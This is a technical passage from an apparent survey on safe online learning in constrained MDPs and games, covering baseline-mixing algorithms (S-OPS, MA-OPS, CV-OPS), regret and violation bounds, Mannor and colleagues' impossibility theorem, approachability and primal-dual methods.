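We call the known policy the baseline, and its margin $d$ is the slack the learner can count on. The learner needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, so $d$ may be small because the baseline is risky or because the operator knows little about it. The margin $d$ can't exceed the Slater margin $\rho$, the largest slack of any policy.

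S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), which Stradi and colleagues designed alongside SV-OPS, uses this slack to explore. Before each episode, it does the following.

1. It picks a promising policy from the optimistic feasible set, as SV-OPS would.
2. It computes a pessimistic cost for this policy, using the highest plausible cost of each state-action pair and the highest plausible probability of visiting it.
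3. If the pessimistic cost is within the limit, it plays the promising policy.
4. Otherwise it tosses a biased coin and plays either the baseline or the promising policy for the whole episode.

Let $w$ be the amount by which the pessimistic cost exceeds the limit, and $\beta$ the probability of playing the baseline. The expected constraint value of the episode is then at most $(1-\beta)w - \beta d$. S-OPS chooses the smallest $\beta$ that brings this down to zero:

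$$\beta = \frac{w}{w+d}.$$

Suppose the limit is 1, the baseline has a cost of 0.5 and the promising policy has a pessimistic cost of 1.5. Then $w$ and $d$ are both 0.5, so $\beta = 1/2$, and the expected cost is at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 1.5 = 1$. With several constraints, the algorithm calculates $\beta$ for each and uses the largest.

As the learner collects data, the pessimistic cost approaches the true one and the baseline becomes less necessary. How quickly this happens depends on the margin:

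| Pessimistic excess $w$ | Baseline probability, $d = 0.5$ | Baseline probability, $d = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some exploration is possible even in the first episode, when the learner must assume the worst possible cost. In the two-step trip from earlier, the cost is at most 1 per step and the limit is 0.5, so $w = 1.5$. If the operator knows that always driving slowly has zero cost, then $d = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the car can try something else on a quarter of its first trips.

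The guarantee applies to the expected cost of each episode, and the expectation includes the coin toss. If the promising policy in the example really has a cost of 1.5, half of such episodes follow a policy that is unsafe on its own. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, the confidence intervals hold throughout and every episode is safe in expectation. Otherwise, there is no guarantee for any episode.

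### What the baseline costs

Each baseline episode can cost up to a full episode's reward, so the regret depends on how many there are. Rearranging the mixing formula gives $\beta = (1-\beta)\,w/d$, and the expected number of baseline episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t = \frac1d \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\beta_t)\, w_t .$$

Here $1-\beta_t$ is the probability that the learner runs the promising policy and thus collects data on it. The sum on the right weights each excess $w_t$ by this probability. Since the collected data narrows the confidence intervals, the sum is of order $\sqrt T$, and the number of baseline episodes is of order $\sqrt T/d$.

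This argument comes from Zuo and Stradi. The original analysis by Stradi and colleagues replaced the weight $1-\beta_t$ with its lower bound $d/L$, where $L$ is the number of steps, which gave a regret bound of order $\sqrt T/d^2$ for margins below 1. With $d = 0.01$ and a million episodes, that bound is 10 million, which is uninformative if each episode can lose at most 1, because the total loss then cannot exceed a million. The new bound for the same algorithm is 100,000. Unless stated otherwise, these figures and those below leave out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps.

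### Finding a safer baseline first

The policy the operator knows has a margin of 0.01, but another policy may have a margin of 0.1. S-OPS would have a tenth of the regret with that policy as its baseline. Along with their new analysis of S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi present MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), which searches for such a policy without leaving the safe region and then runs S-OPS with it.

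The search computes $\overline\rho$, the largest slack any policy would have under the most favourable plausible costs and transitions. This is at least $\rho$, because the true values are among the plausible ones. The search also computes $\underline\rho$, the slack the same policy would have under the least favourable plausible costs and transitions. If $\underline\rho \ge \overline\rho/2$, this policy has at least half the largest possible slack and becomes the new baseline. If $d \ge \overline\rho/2$, the old baseline is already good enough. Otherwise, the learner tries the new policy, mixed with the old baseline according to the S-OPS formula, and updates its estimates after each run of the new policy.

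The resulting regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

The first term is the regret of S-OPS with the better baseline. The second is the regret from the search and does not grow with $T$. For $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, the terms are 10,000 and 1,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS with the original baseline. The second term is larger than the first only if $T$ is below $1/d^2$, which is 10,000 episodes in this example.

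The search term comes from counting the explorations and the baseline episodes played before them. The learner explores only while the gap between $\overline\rho$ and $\underline\rho$ exceeds $\rho/2$, so the gaps over $N$ explorations add up to more than $N\rho/2$. They also add up to at most order $\sqrt N$, so $N$ is at most of order $1/\rho^2$, or 100 explorations. Before each exploration, the learner plays the old baseline $w/d$ times on average. Since $w$ is no larger than the gap, the baseline episodes add up to at most order $\sqrt N/d = 1/(d\rho)$, or 1,000 episodes.

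No algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better in its dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithms. For the first term, Zuo and Stradi adapt the earlier argument about two worlds that the learner can hardly tell apart. For the second, they use a baseline that earns 0 and two actions, A and B, that each earn 1. In one world, A has a constraint value of $-\rho$ and B of $+2\rho$. In the other, these values are swapped. Until the learner knows which world it is in, its mixture has to be safe in both, so the total probability of A and B can be at most

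$$\frac{2d}{\rho+2d},$$

which is 1/6 for the margins above. Telling the worlds apart takes on the order of $1/\rho^2$ observations of A or B, and the learner gets one in at most a sixth of the episodes. In the meantime, it loses at least 5/6 of the possible reward.

The proof establishes how the loss scales but gives only a weak bound on its size. Its constant is 1/1,152, so the guaranteed loss from this second argument is only about 1 for these margins. The examples also have a single state and three actions, so they do not show how regret must grow with the number of states. The upper bound grows steeply with the number of states, because the bound on the length of the search contains an additional factor of $L^2|X|^2|A|$, which is 40 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps.

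### Starting without a baseline

If the learner knows no strictly safe policy, some violation is unavoidable, but it need not grow with $T$. CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), the third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, first searches for a strictly safe baseline policy, ignoring the reward it earns and the violations it incurs while searching.

CV-OPS first combines two learning algorithms. One chooses policies with low cost, and the other shifts weight to whichever constraint those policies violate most, so that the first has to reduce that violation. If a policy with slack $\rho$ exists, the accumulated slack eventually grows like $\rho t$, while the learning errors and random noise grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt t$. Once the slack is clearly larger than the errors and noise, CV-OPS ends this phase. Its new baseline is a random choice among all the policies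 played so far, and its estimate of the margin lies between $\rho/2$ and $\rho$ with high probability. It then switches to S-OPS, so that all further episodes are safe in expectation.

The search takes at most order $1/\rho^4$ episodes, which also limits the total positive violation. Comparing $\rho t$ with $\sqrt t$ suggests order $1/\rho^2$, and Stradi and colleagues note that a policy learner whose regret bound has no logarithm of $T$ would achieve this smaller bound.

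For $\rho = 0.1$, $d = 0.01$ and a million episodes, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Algorithm | Known baseline | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | No | $\sqrt T$ = 1,000 | $\sqrt T$ = 1,000 |
| CV-OPS | No | $\sqrt T/\rho^2 + 1/\rho^4$ = 110,000 | $1/\rho^4$ = 10,000 |
| S-OPS | Yes | $\sqrt T/d$ = 100,000 | 0 |
| MA-OPS | Yes | $\sqrt T/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ = 11,000 | 0 |

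A constant violation bound can still be large. With these numbers, CV-OPS has a better violation bound than SV-OPS only after 100 million episodes. The regret bound of CV-OPS still relies on the old analysis of S-OPS, and the new analysis would probably reduce its $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ term to $\sqrt T/\rho$.

Another approach is to plan with a slightly stricter limit than the real one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) does this with a safety margin that shrinks over time. A larger margin reduces violation but increases regret, because the learner also rules out some safe policies.

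### When every single action has to be safe

S-OPS can try a dangerous policy by mixing it with a baseline, because only the expected cost has to stay within the limit. If each action has to be safe, mixing does not work, and the learner needs a way to infer from safe actions whether others are safe.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study when this is possible. Their learner knows a class of functions that contains the true constraint function, which stays fixed, and a set of actions that are safe under every function in the class that the problem allows. It sees the losses of all actions but only a noisy constraint value for the action it took. From these observations it forms two sets:

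- the optimistic set contains every action that is safe under *at least one* function still compatible with the data;
- the pessimistic set contains every action that is safe under *all* of them.

An ordinary online learning algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set, and a mapping converts it into one from the pessimistic set. The converted action must either yield nearly as much reward as the proposed one or provide information that enlarges the pessimistic set.

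If the constraint is linear, the learner can meet it in every round by shrinking any proposed action that might be unsafe. Suppose a car's risk is $f$ times its speed, with speed between 0 and 1, an unknown $f$ of at most 1 and a risk limit of 0.3. Speeds up to 0.3 are safe whatever $f$ is. If tests at this speed show that $f$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, speeds up to 0.5 are certainly safe and speeds up to 0.75 might be. The learner then reduces a proposed speed of 0.75 to 0.5, which still measures $f$ more clearly than driving at 0.3. With linear losses, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, while the best earlier method for this setting, which explored first and exploited later, had a bound of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

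The learner can also get stuck. If $f$ could be arbitrarily large, only a speed of 0 would be certain to be safe, and a parked car provides no information about $f$. In general, the learner cannot leave a set of safe actions if the set includes all those known to be safe at the start and even exact knowledge of the constraint on the set would not prove any other action safe. Sridharan and Yoo show that safe learning is impossible if there is such a set and every action in it is worse than the best safe action by at least some $c > 0$, because the regret is then at least $cT$.

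When a finite list of actions has unrelated constraint values, testing one action gives no information about the others, so a learner that must take only safe actions can never try a new one. S-OPS avoids this problem because it chooses among mixtures, whose expected costs are related.

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a partial converse. If their measure of the difficulty of safe learning stays above zero on average as $T$ grows, such a set exists and sublinear regret is impossible. This result is asymptotic and gives no minimum loss for a given number of rounds. Their positive result for general function classes establishes that a suitable algorithm exists but does not always provide a practical one.

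### A safe policy at the end of training

Some applications only require that the policy be safe once training is over, for instance because training takes place in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes this takes. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best safe reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short in reward by $\varepsilon$ but must not exceed the limit at all. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $L$ steps, the required numbers of episodes are of order

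$$\frac{SAL^3}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SAL^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2} \quad\text{(strict)}.$$

Relaxed feasibility is therefore no harder than learning without a constraint, which requires the same number of episodes. Strict feasibility takes $(L/\rho)^2$ times as many. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, relaxed feasibility takes 8 million episodes and strict feasibility takes 800 million.

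The factor arises because the algorithm ensures safety by training with a limit that is stricter by some amount $s$, so that errors smaller than $s$ do no harm. One policy that meets the stricter limit is a mixture that plays the safest policy with probability $s/\rho$ and the best safe policy otherwise. This loses at most $Ls/\rho$ in reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon/2$, $s$ can be at most $\rho\varepsilon/(2L)$, or 0.05 in the example. The learner must therefore estimate costs to within 0.05 instead of 1, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. A lower bound of the same order shows that other algorithms can't avoid this factor either, even if they can test any action in any state at will.

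Strict feasibility of the final policy does not guarantee that every training episode met the constraint. The final policy is chosen at random from all the policies used in training, so its expected cost is the average of theirs, and policies under the limit can offset policies that exceed it.

### When the constraint moves

So far the constraint has followed a fixed distribution or, for Sridharan and Yoo, has been a fixed function. If it changes over time, an action that was safe in the last round may no longer be safe in the next. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, nevertheless guarantee zero violation in every round, provided the changes are slow. They assume that

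- no action's constraint value changes by more than $\nu$ from one round to the next, and the learner knows $\nu$;
- the learner sees the whole constraint function, without noise, after each round;
- it knows a safe first action;
- in every round, some action satisfies the constraint with at least a fixed margin.

Their simplest algorithm picks the best action for the previous round's reward function among those that satisfied the previous constraint with a slack of at least $\nu$. Safety follows in one line:

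$$g_t(x_t) \;\le\; g_{t-1}(x_t) + \nu \;\le\; 0 .$$

This holds with certainty and for the action itself, because the feedback has no noise and there is nothing to estimate statistically.

Performance is harder to guarantee. Hamoud and colleagues compare the learner with the best safe action of *each* round, a much stronger comparator than a single fixed action. If $V$ is the total change in rewards and constraints over all $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt{VT}$ for suitably curved reward functions. With constant rewards and a constraint that moves by $\nu$ in every round, $V = \nu T$, so the average regret per round is of order $\sqrt\nu$. If $\nu = 0.0001$, the average regret is about 0.01 per round, however long the learner plays. For sublinear regret, the total change in both rewards and constraints must be sublinear.

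The simple algorithm has to solve a constrained optimisation problem in every round. A version that needs less computation replaces the constraint with a penalty on risk and adjusts the penalty after each round. It uses large steps when the best action under the current penalty is less than $\nu$ from the limit and small steps otherwise. For curved rewards, its regret is of the same order as the simple algorithm's. For general concave rewards the bounds are weaker, $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the simple algorithm and $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$ for the penalty version. With a million rounds and $V = 1{,}000$, the bounds are 0.1 and about 0.37 per round.

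Slow drift is a reasonable assumption for tyre wear, but not for ice that forms overnight. In the car example, the constraint value of a fast trip jumps from 0 to 1 when the road freezes. The learner would need a slack of 1 on the dry road to absorb this jump, but even driving slowly provides only 0.5.

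## Why can no learner keep both regret and violation small against an adversarial constraint?

When the constraint can jump without warning, a learner has to decide how much risk to take before it knows whether later rounds will provide enough slack to offset any violations. Mannor and colleagues proved that every learner faces some problems on which either its regret against the best action that is safe on average or its signed violation grows in proportion to $T$. Their proof uses a game with only two actions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had already announced the result in 2006 in *Online Learning with Constraints*.

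### The game

In each round, the learner picks a row and its opponent, Nature, picks a column at the same time. Each cell gives the reward, then the constraint value.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| Risky row | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Cautious row | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The learner knows this table and sees Nature's column after each round, so it has full feedback. Only the future columns are unknown to it.

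Let $q$ be the share of rounds in which Nature plays column two. A fixed mixture that plays the risky row with probability $p$ has an average reward of $p - (1-p)q$ and an average constraint value of $2pq - 1$. Both increase with $p$, so the best safe mixture uses the largest $p$ that keeps $2pq - 1$ at or below zero. This is $p = 1$ if $q \le 1/2$ and $p = 1/(2q)$ otherwise. The comparator's average reward is therefore

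$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le 1/2,\\[2pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac1{2q} - q & \text{if } q \ge 1/2.\end{cases}$$

Mannor and colleagues call this function the reward-in-hindsight. It stays at 1 up to $q = 1/2$ and then falls to 0 at $q = 1$. Rewards in this game range from −1 to 1, so rescaling them to the usual 0 to 1 would halve every regret below.

### Nature's switching strategy

Nature can prevent the learner from reaching $r^*$ by repeating two steps:

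1. Play column two until the risky row makes up at most 3/4 of all the learner's moves so far.
2. Play column one for as many rounds as step 1 has just lasted.

If at some point step 1 never ends, the learner plays the risky row more than 3/4 of the time while almost all columns are column two. Its average constraint value is at least $2 \times 3/4 - 1 = 1/2$ in the long run, so its violation grows linearly.

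Otherwise both steps recur forever. At the end of each step 2, Nature has played the two columns equally often, so $q = 1/2$ and the comparator has earned 1 per round. Say the latest step 1 ended after round $s$ and step 2 after round $t$. By round $s$ the learner had played the risky row at most $3s/4$ times. Step 2 lasted at most $s$ rounds, so $s \ge t/2$. Even if the learner played the risky row throughout step 2, its total number of risky rounds is at most

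$$\tfrac34 s + (t - s) \;=\; t - \tfrac{s}{4} \;\le\; \tfrac78 t .$$

The cautious row's reward never exceeds 0, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8 and its regret is at least $t/8$. The same bounds hold at the end of every cycle, however long the game lasts. The 7/8 bound is loose because it ignores the cautious row's reward of −1 under column two. Counting these losses lowers the bound to 3/4 in the first cycle.

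Nature's choice of column depends only on the learner's past moves, so each column can be revealed before the learner acts. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith, 2022) uses this to strengthen the theorem, showing that even a learner that sees each round's reward and constraint before acting has regret or violation of at least $t/8$ at infinitely many rounds $t$.

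### A version with a fixed number of rounds

The switching strategy reacts to the learner and has no fixed end. A similar argument works when the learner knows $T$ and Nature ignores what the learner does.

Nature plays column two for the first $T/2$ rounds. Let $a$ be the share of these rounds in which the learner plays the risky row. The learner's average reward and average constraint value in this half are both $2a - 1$. Nature then continues in one of two ways.

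If the adversary plays column one throughout the second half, then $q = 1/2$ overall and the comparator earns $T$. The learner earns $(2a-1)T/2$ in the first half and at most $T/2$ in the second, for a total of at most $aT$. Its regret is therefore at least $(1-a)T$.

*A fair coin flip in every round.* Now $q = 3/4$ and the comparator earns $r^*(3/4)\,T = 5T/12$. In the second half the risky row earns 1 at an average constraint value of 0, while the cautious row earns $-1/2$ on average at a value of −1. Let $b$ be the share of risky rounds in this half. To end without violation, the learner needs

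$$\frac T2\bigl[(2a-1) - (1-b)\bigr] \le 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b \le 2 - 2a .$$

Its total reward is then

$$\frac T2\Bigl[(2a-1) + b - \frac{1-b}{2}\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac T2\Bigl(\frac32 - a\Bigr),$$

and its regret is at least $5T/12 - 3T/4 + aT/2 = (a/2 - 1/3)T$.

The learner has to choose $a$ before the two continuations differ. A higher $a$ lowers the first regret and raises the second. The two are equal at $a = 8/9$, where both are $T/9$, so at least one regret is $T/9$ or more whatever the learner does. Over 10,000 rounds, $T/9$ is about 1,100.

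Accepting some violation lowers the bound on the worse regret only by the amount of violation accepted. If the learner may end with a violation of $vT$, it can raise $b$ by $2v$ and earn up to $3vT/2$ more after the coin flips. The two regrets are then equal at $a = 8/9 + v$, and the worse of them is at least $T/9 - vT$. To avoid linear regret in both cases, the learner must therefore be prepared to accept a violation of about $T/9$. These bounds omit terms of order $\sqrt T$ from the randomness of the coin flips. They also hold for a learner that randomises, with $a$ and $b$ as expected shares.

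This argument works only if the learner cannot see each coin flip before acting. A learner that could would play the risky row for the whole first half, and afterwards play it only on column one. It would finish with no violation and a reward of $T/2$, more than the comparator's $5T/12$, though its violation halfway through would be $T/2$. Anderson and colleagues can rule out even learners with this foresight because they require violation to be small at every late round, not just at a known final round.

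*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) also uses two problems that are identical for the first $T/2$ rounds, but uses them to prove an upper bound on the fraction of the comparator's reward that a learner can guarantee.

### Why experience does not help

In the first half, playing the risky row instead of the cautious row earns 2 more and raises the violation by 2, so the learner gains one unit of reward per unit of violation. If column one follows, every later round provides a unit of slack with no loss of reward, and the learner should have played the risky row as much as it could. If coin flips follow, the learner has to offset the earlier violation by playing the cautious row, which gives up 1.5 units of reward for each unit of slack. It would then have earned more by playing the cautious row in the first half. The learner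 cannot tell during the first half which of the two will follow.

With a fixed distribution, the past does contain this information. Suppose the rounds of the first continuation, $T/2$ of each column, are shuffled. The comparator's total reward and total constraint value stay the same, but about half of any long stretch of early rounds are now column two, so the learner soon learns that the risky row is safe on average, or very nearly so, and can keep playing it. In the original order, the risky row's constraint value averages +1 over the first half and 0 over the whole game, and no confidence interval based on the first half would reveal the difference.

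### What the proof needs

The difficulty arises only if the constraint changes with Nature's moves. If each row had the same constraint value in both columns, the set of safe mixtures would be fixed, and Mannor and colleagues show that the learner could then attain $r^*$ even if the rewards varied. Stradi and colleagues note, however, that the difficulty remains when only the constraints are adversarial. In the finite version, if the cautious row has reward 0 in both columns, the rewards never change, and the same calculation gives a regret of at least $T/12$ instead of $T/9$.

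The comparator has to be safe only on average. When column one follows column two, the comparator plays the risky row in every round, even though this violates the constraint throughout the first half. If it had to be safe in every round, it could play the risky row in at most half of them and would earn only $(1-q)/2$ per round, which a learner can match. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) introduced its window requirement for the comparator to get around the theorem.

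The proof does not depend on many other difficulties that a learner can face. The learner has full feedback and knows the table, whose entries contain no noise. There is only one state. The cautious row has a slack of 1 in every round, so the Slater margin is as large as possible and the learner knows a strictly safe action from the start. More computing power would not help, because the learner lacks information about future rounds.

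### The highest target a learner can reach

The learner cannot attain $r^*$ because Nature can produce the same $q$ in different ways. It can reach $q = 1/2$ by mixing the columns evenly, or by playing only column two and then only column one. In the second case, a learner that stays within the limit earns 0 per round in the first half and 1 per round in the second, for an average of 1/2, while the comparator earns $r^*(1/2) = 1$.

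This suggests a lower target, the convex hull of $r^*$. It is the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds $r^*$. In this game it is the straight line $1 - q$ between the two end points:

| Share $q$ of column two | Reward-in-hindsight $r^*(q)$ | Convex hull $1-q$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

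The learner can attain the line in this game by playing the risky row when the signed violation so far is −1 or lower, and the cautious row otherwise. The signed violation then never exceeds 0. The learner plays the cautious row only when the signed violation is exactly 0, which happens only at the start and after a risky round under column two, so cautious rounds outnumber risky rounds under column two by at most one. Each of those risky rounds earns 1, while a cautious round loses at most 1 under column two and nothing under column one. Together, these risky and cautious rounds therefore earn at least the number of cautious rounds under column one, minus 1. Each risky round under column one also earns 1, so the total reward is at least the number of column-one rounds minus 1, or $(1-q)T - 1$.

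If $r^*$ is already convex, it equals its hull and the learner loses nothing. The car example from the first section is such a case. With a share $q$ of icy trips, the car can drive fast with a probability of up to

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.4q}{0.5 + 0.6q},$$

which is convex in $q$, and so is the resulting reward. An adversary that can only choose between dry and icy trips therefore cannot stop the car from matching the safe-on-average comparator. On a dry road, the car has to give up 1.6 units of reward for each unit of slack, while on ice a unit of slack is worth only about 0.7. Moving slack from dry trips to icy ones is a bad trade, and the comparator makes it only because it has to use the same mixture on both. In the two-by-two game, column one provides slack for free even when the learner plays the risky row, so the comparator gains from moving it. A car would face the same problem if fast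 trips on dry roads left some slack.

### Why one constraint rules out anything higher

Mannor and colleagues prove that with a single constraint no learner can attain a continuous target that exceeds the hull anywhere. The hull's value at any $q$ is a weighted average of values of $r^*$ at other points. At $q = 1/2$, for instance, it is the average of $r^*(0)$ and $r^*(1)$. Nature plays the corresponding mixtures of columns in blocks, with lengths proportional to the weights.

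The learner has to be within the limit, or very close to it, at the end of every block, since the theorem requires the average violation to vanish at all late times. It can save slack in one block and use it in a later one, but it can't exceed the limit first and make up for it later. Nature therefore orders the blocks from the one where an extra unit of slack would earn the most reward to the one where it would earn the least, so that saving slack never increases the total reward. The best the learner can do is meet the limit in each block separately, which earns exactly the weighted average.

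In the two-by-two game, a unit of slack is worth 1 under column two and nothing under column one, so the adversary plays column two first. The learner's regret is then $T/2$, compared with $T/9$ in the finite version, where the learner could violate the constraint and then make up for it by a known final round.

The proof depends on ranking the blocks by the value of slack. With two constraints there are two kinds of slack, and the ranking may differ between them. Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is still the best target in that case. In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014) found that a learner can sometimes do strictly better when the reward has several components. With a single reward, their method has the same target as before.

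### Reaching the hull in other games

The simple rule above works because the cautious row is always safe and the rewards happen to cancel. For games in general, Mannor and colleagues use approachability, David Blackwell's 1956 theory of repeated games with several payoffs at once. The learner tries to steer its average payoff vector into a target set, whatever the opponent does. If the set is closed and convex, this is possible exactly when, for every mixture $q$ of columns, some mixture of rows puts the expected payoff in the set. The learner does not need to know $q$ when it acts.

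The payoff vector consists of the reward, the constraint value and the column. One possible target is the set of all points with a reward of at least $r^*(q)$ and a constraint value of at most 0. The best safe mixture is a response to every $q$, but the set is not convex. It contains a point with $q = 0$ and reward 1 and another with $q = 1$ and reward 0, but not the point halfway between them, whose reward of 1/2 is below $r^*(1/2) = 1$. Replacing $r^*$ with its hull makes the set convex, and the same responses still work because the hull is never higher than $r^*$.

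Blackwell's strategy must find the nearest point of the target set in every round, which can be difficult when the hull has no simple formula. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) avoids this step. Its learner keeps a running average of its actual payoffs and another of the payoffs it would like to have had. In each round it does the following.

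1. It computes the difference $\lambda$ between the desired average and the actual one.
2. It solves an ordinary zero-sum game in which only the payoff in the direction of $\lambda$ counts. The solution consists of a mixture of rows and a hypothetical mixture of columns.
3. It plays that mixture of rows.
4. It adds to its desired payoffs what the best safe response to the hypothetical columns would have brought.

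In the direction of $\lambda$, the learner's mixture does at least as well against Nature's actual column as any response does against the hypothetical columns, so the new payoffs never push the two averages further apart in that direction. If $D$ is the largest distance between two payoff vectors, the squared distance between the two totals grows by at most $D^2$ per round, so after $n$ rounds the averages are at most $D/\sqrt n$ apart. For the two-by-two game, $D$ is about 2.8, so the distance to the target set is at most 0.028 after 10,000 rounds. Mannor and colleagues had derived a rate of $n^{-1/3}$ from the general theory and thought $n^{-1/2}$ might be possible.

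They also gave a strategy based on forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if column two comes up in about 70% of the rounds for which it forecast a 70% chance, and likewise for every other forecast. If a learner always plays the best safe response to a calibrated forecast, then on the rounds with a 70% forecast it earns about $r^*(0.7)$ per round and meets the constraint on average. Over the whole game it earns a weighted average of such values of $r^*$, which is never below the hull.

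Computing calibrated forecasts takes a lot of computation, so Mannor and colleagues tested two simpler methods on a processor that can sleep to save power but must limit the delays its user notices. One method forecasts from recent events. The other penalizes violation, doubling the penalty when the average level of delay is too high and halving it otherwise. On a 90-minute recording with more than 500,000 interrupts, the forecasting method saved more power at the same average level of delay, although neither method came with a guarantee.

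### When Nature does not use all its options

The hull protects against every sequence of columns, including many that may never occur. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that reach a better target if the adversary stays within a smaller set of moves, even though the learner does not know this set in advance.

In the two-by-two game, let Nature choose a share of column two in each round, and let the learner see this share afterwards. If the share is always between 1/2 and 1, the learner can attain $r^*$, because $r^*$ is convex on that interval. The learner can also attain $r^*$ if the share never exceeds 1/2, because $r^*$ is constant there. The gap between $r^*$ and the attainable target appears only when Nature's choices fall on both sides of 1/2.

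Earlier algorithms for this problem relied on calibrated forecasts and converged extremely slowly when the adversary had many possible moves. Marinov and colleagues' efficient algorithm approaches the smaller target at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, and one that needs more computation does so at $T^{-1/3}$. If the adversary's set of moves has at most two dimensions, as it does here, they achieve $T^{-1/2}$, the best possible rate. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can match this rate in higher dimensions.

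## How do primal-dual methods work, and where does the adversary break them?

The optimistic feasible set relies on averages of past constraint values, which do not reliably predict the next value when an adversary picks it. Primal-dual methods do not use these averages. They penalise violation, raising the penalty after unsafe rounds and lowering it after safe ones, and use an ordinary online learning algorithm to choose actions that maximise reward minus penalty. If the constraint follows a fixed distribution, regret and signed violation are both of order $\sqrt T$. The proof also shows that an adversary can make exactly one term in the analysis grow linearly in $T$.

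### A price on violation

At a price of $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of violation, action $x$ is worth

$$\mathcal L_t(x,\lambda) = f_t(x) - \lambda\, g_t(x)$$

in round $t$. This expression is the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The method treats the choice of $x$ and $\lambda$ as a game between two learning algorithms. The primal player picks the action and tries to make the Lagrangian large, while the dual player sets the multiplier and tries to make it small. The dual player has full feedback even if the learner has only bandit feedback, because $g_t(x_t)$ is all it needs to work out what any other multiplier would have brought.

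In the car example with ice on a random half of trips, a fast trip is worth $1 - 0.5\lambda$ on average and a slow trip $0.2 + 0.3\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, where violation carries no penalty, driving fast is better. At $\lambda = 2$, a fast trip is worth 0 and a slow one 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, both are worth 0.5, which equals the average reward per trip of the best safe mixture.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the two values are equal whenever the Slater margin $\rho$ is positive, even if the dual player may only use multipliers up to $1/\rho$. Larger multipliers don't help the dual player. Since rewards are never negative, the safest mixture has a value of at least $\lambda\rho$, which exceeds the largest possible reward when $\lambda > 1/\rho$.

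The usual dual player follows a gradient rule with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\, g_t(x_t)\}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0.$$

Here are four trips with $\eta = 0.5$. To keep the example short, we assume the primal player already knows that driving fast is better on average whenever $\lambda_t$ is below 1.

| Trip | $\lambda_t$ | Action | Road | $g_t(x_t)$ | $\lambda_{t+1}$ |
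|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | icy | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | fast | icy | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | slow | dry | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | fast | dry | 0 | 0.75 |

The signed violation after four trips is 1.5, and the multiplier is half that. In general, the rule for $\lambda$ is the battery rule from the first section with every withdrawal scaled by $\eta$, so $\lambda_{t+1}/\eta$ is the battery's current shortfall. Bounding the multiplier in all rounds therefore also bounds the budget violation, and hence the signed violation. Real algorithms take much smaller steps, typically of order $1/\sqrt T$.

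### Adding up the two regrets

Suppose the primal player's regret against the comparator $x^*$ is at most $R^P$. Its payoffs are the Lagrangian values, so

$$\sum_t \bigl[f_t(x^*) - \lambda_t g_t(x^*)\bigr] - \sum_t \bigl[f_t(x_t) - \lambda_t g_t(x_t)\bigr] \;\le\; R^P .$$

Suppose also that the dual player's regret against a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ is at most $R^D(\lambda)$:

$$\sum_t \lambda\, g_t(x_t) - \sum_t \lambda_t g_t(x_t) \;\le\; R^D(\lambda).$$

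When we add these inequalities, the terms $\lambda_t g_t(x_t)$ cancel. With $R_T$ for the learner's regret and $V_T$ for its signed violation, this leaves

$$R_T + \lambda V_T \;\le\; R^P + R^D(\lambda) + \sum_{t} \lambda_t\, g_t(x^*).$$

The last sum is the comparator term, which charges the comparator for its own violations at the learner's current prices.

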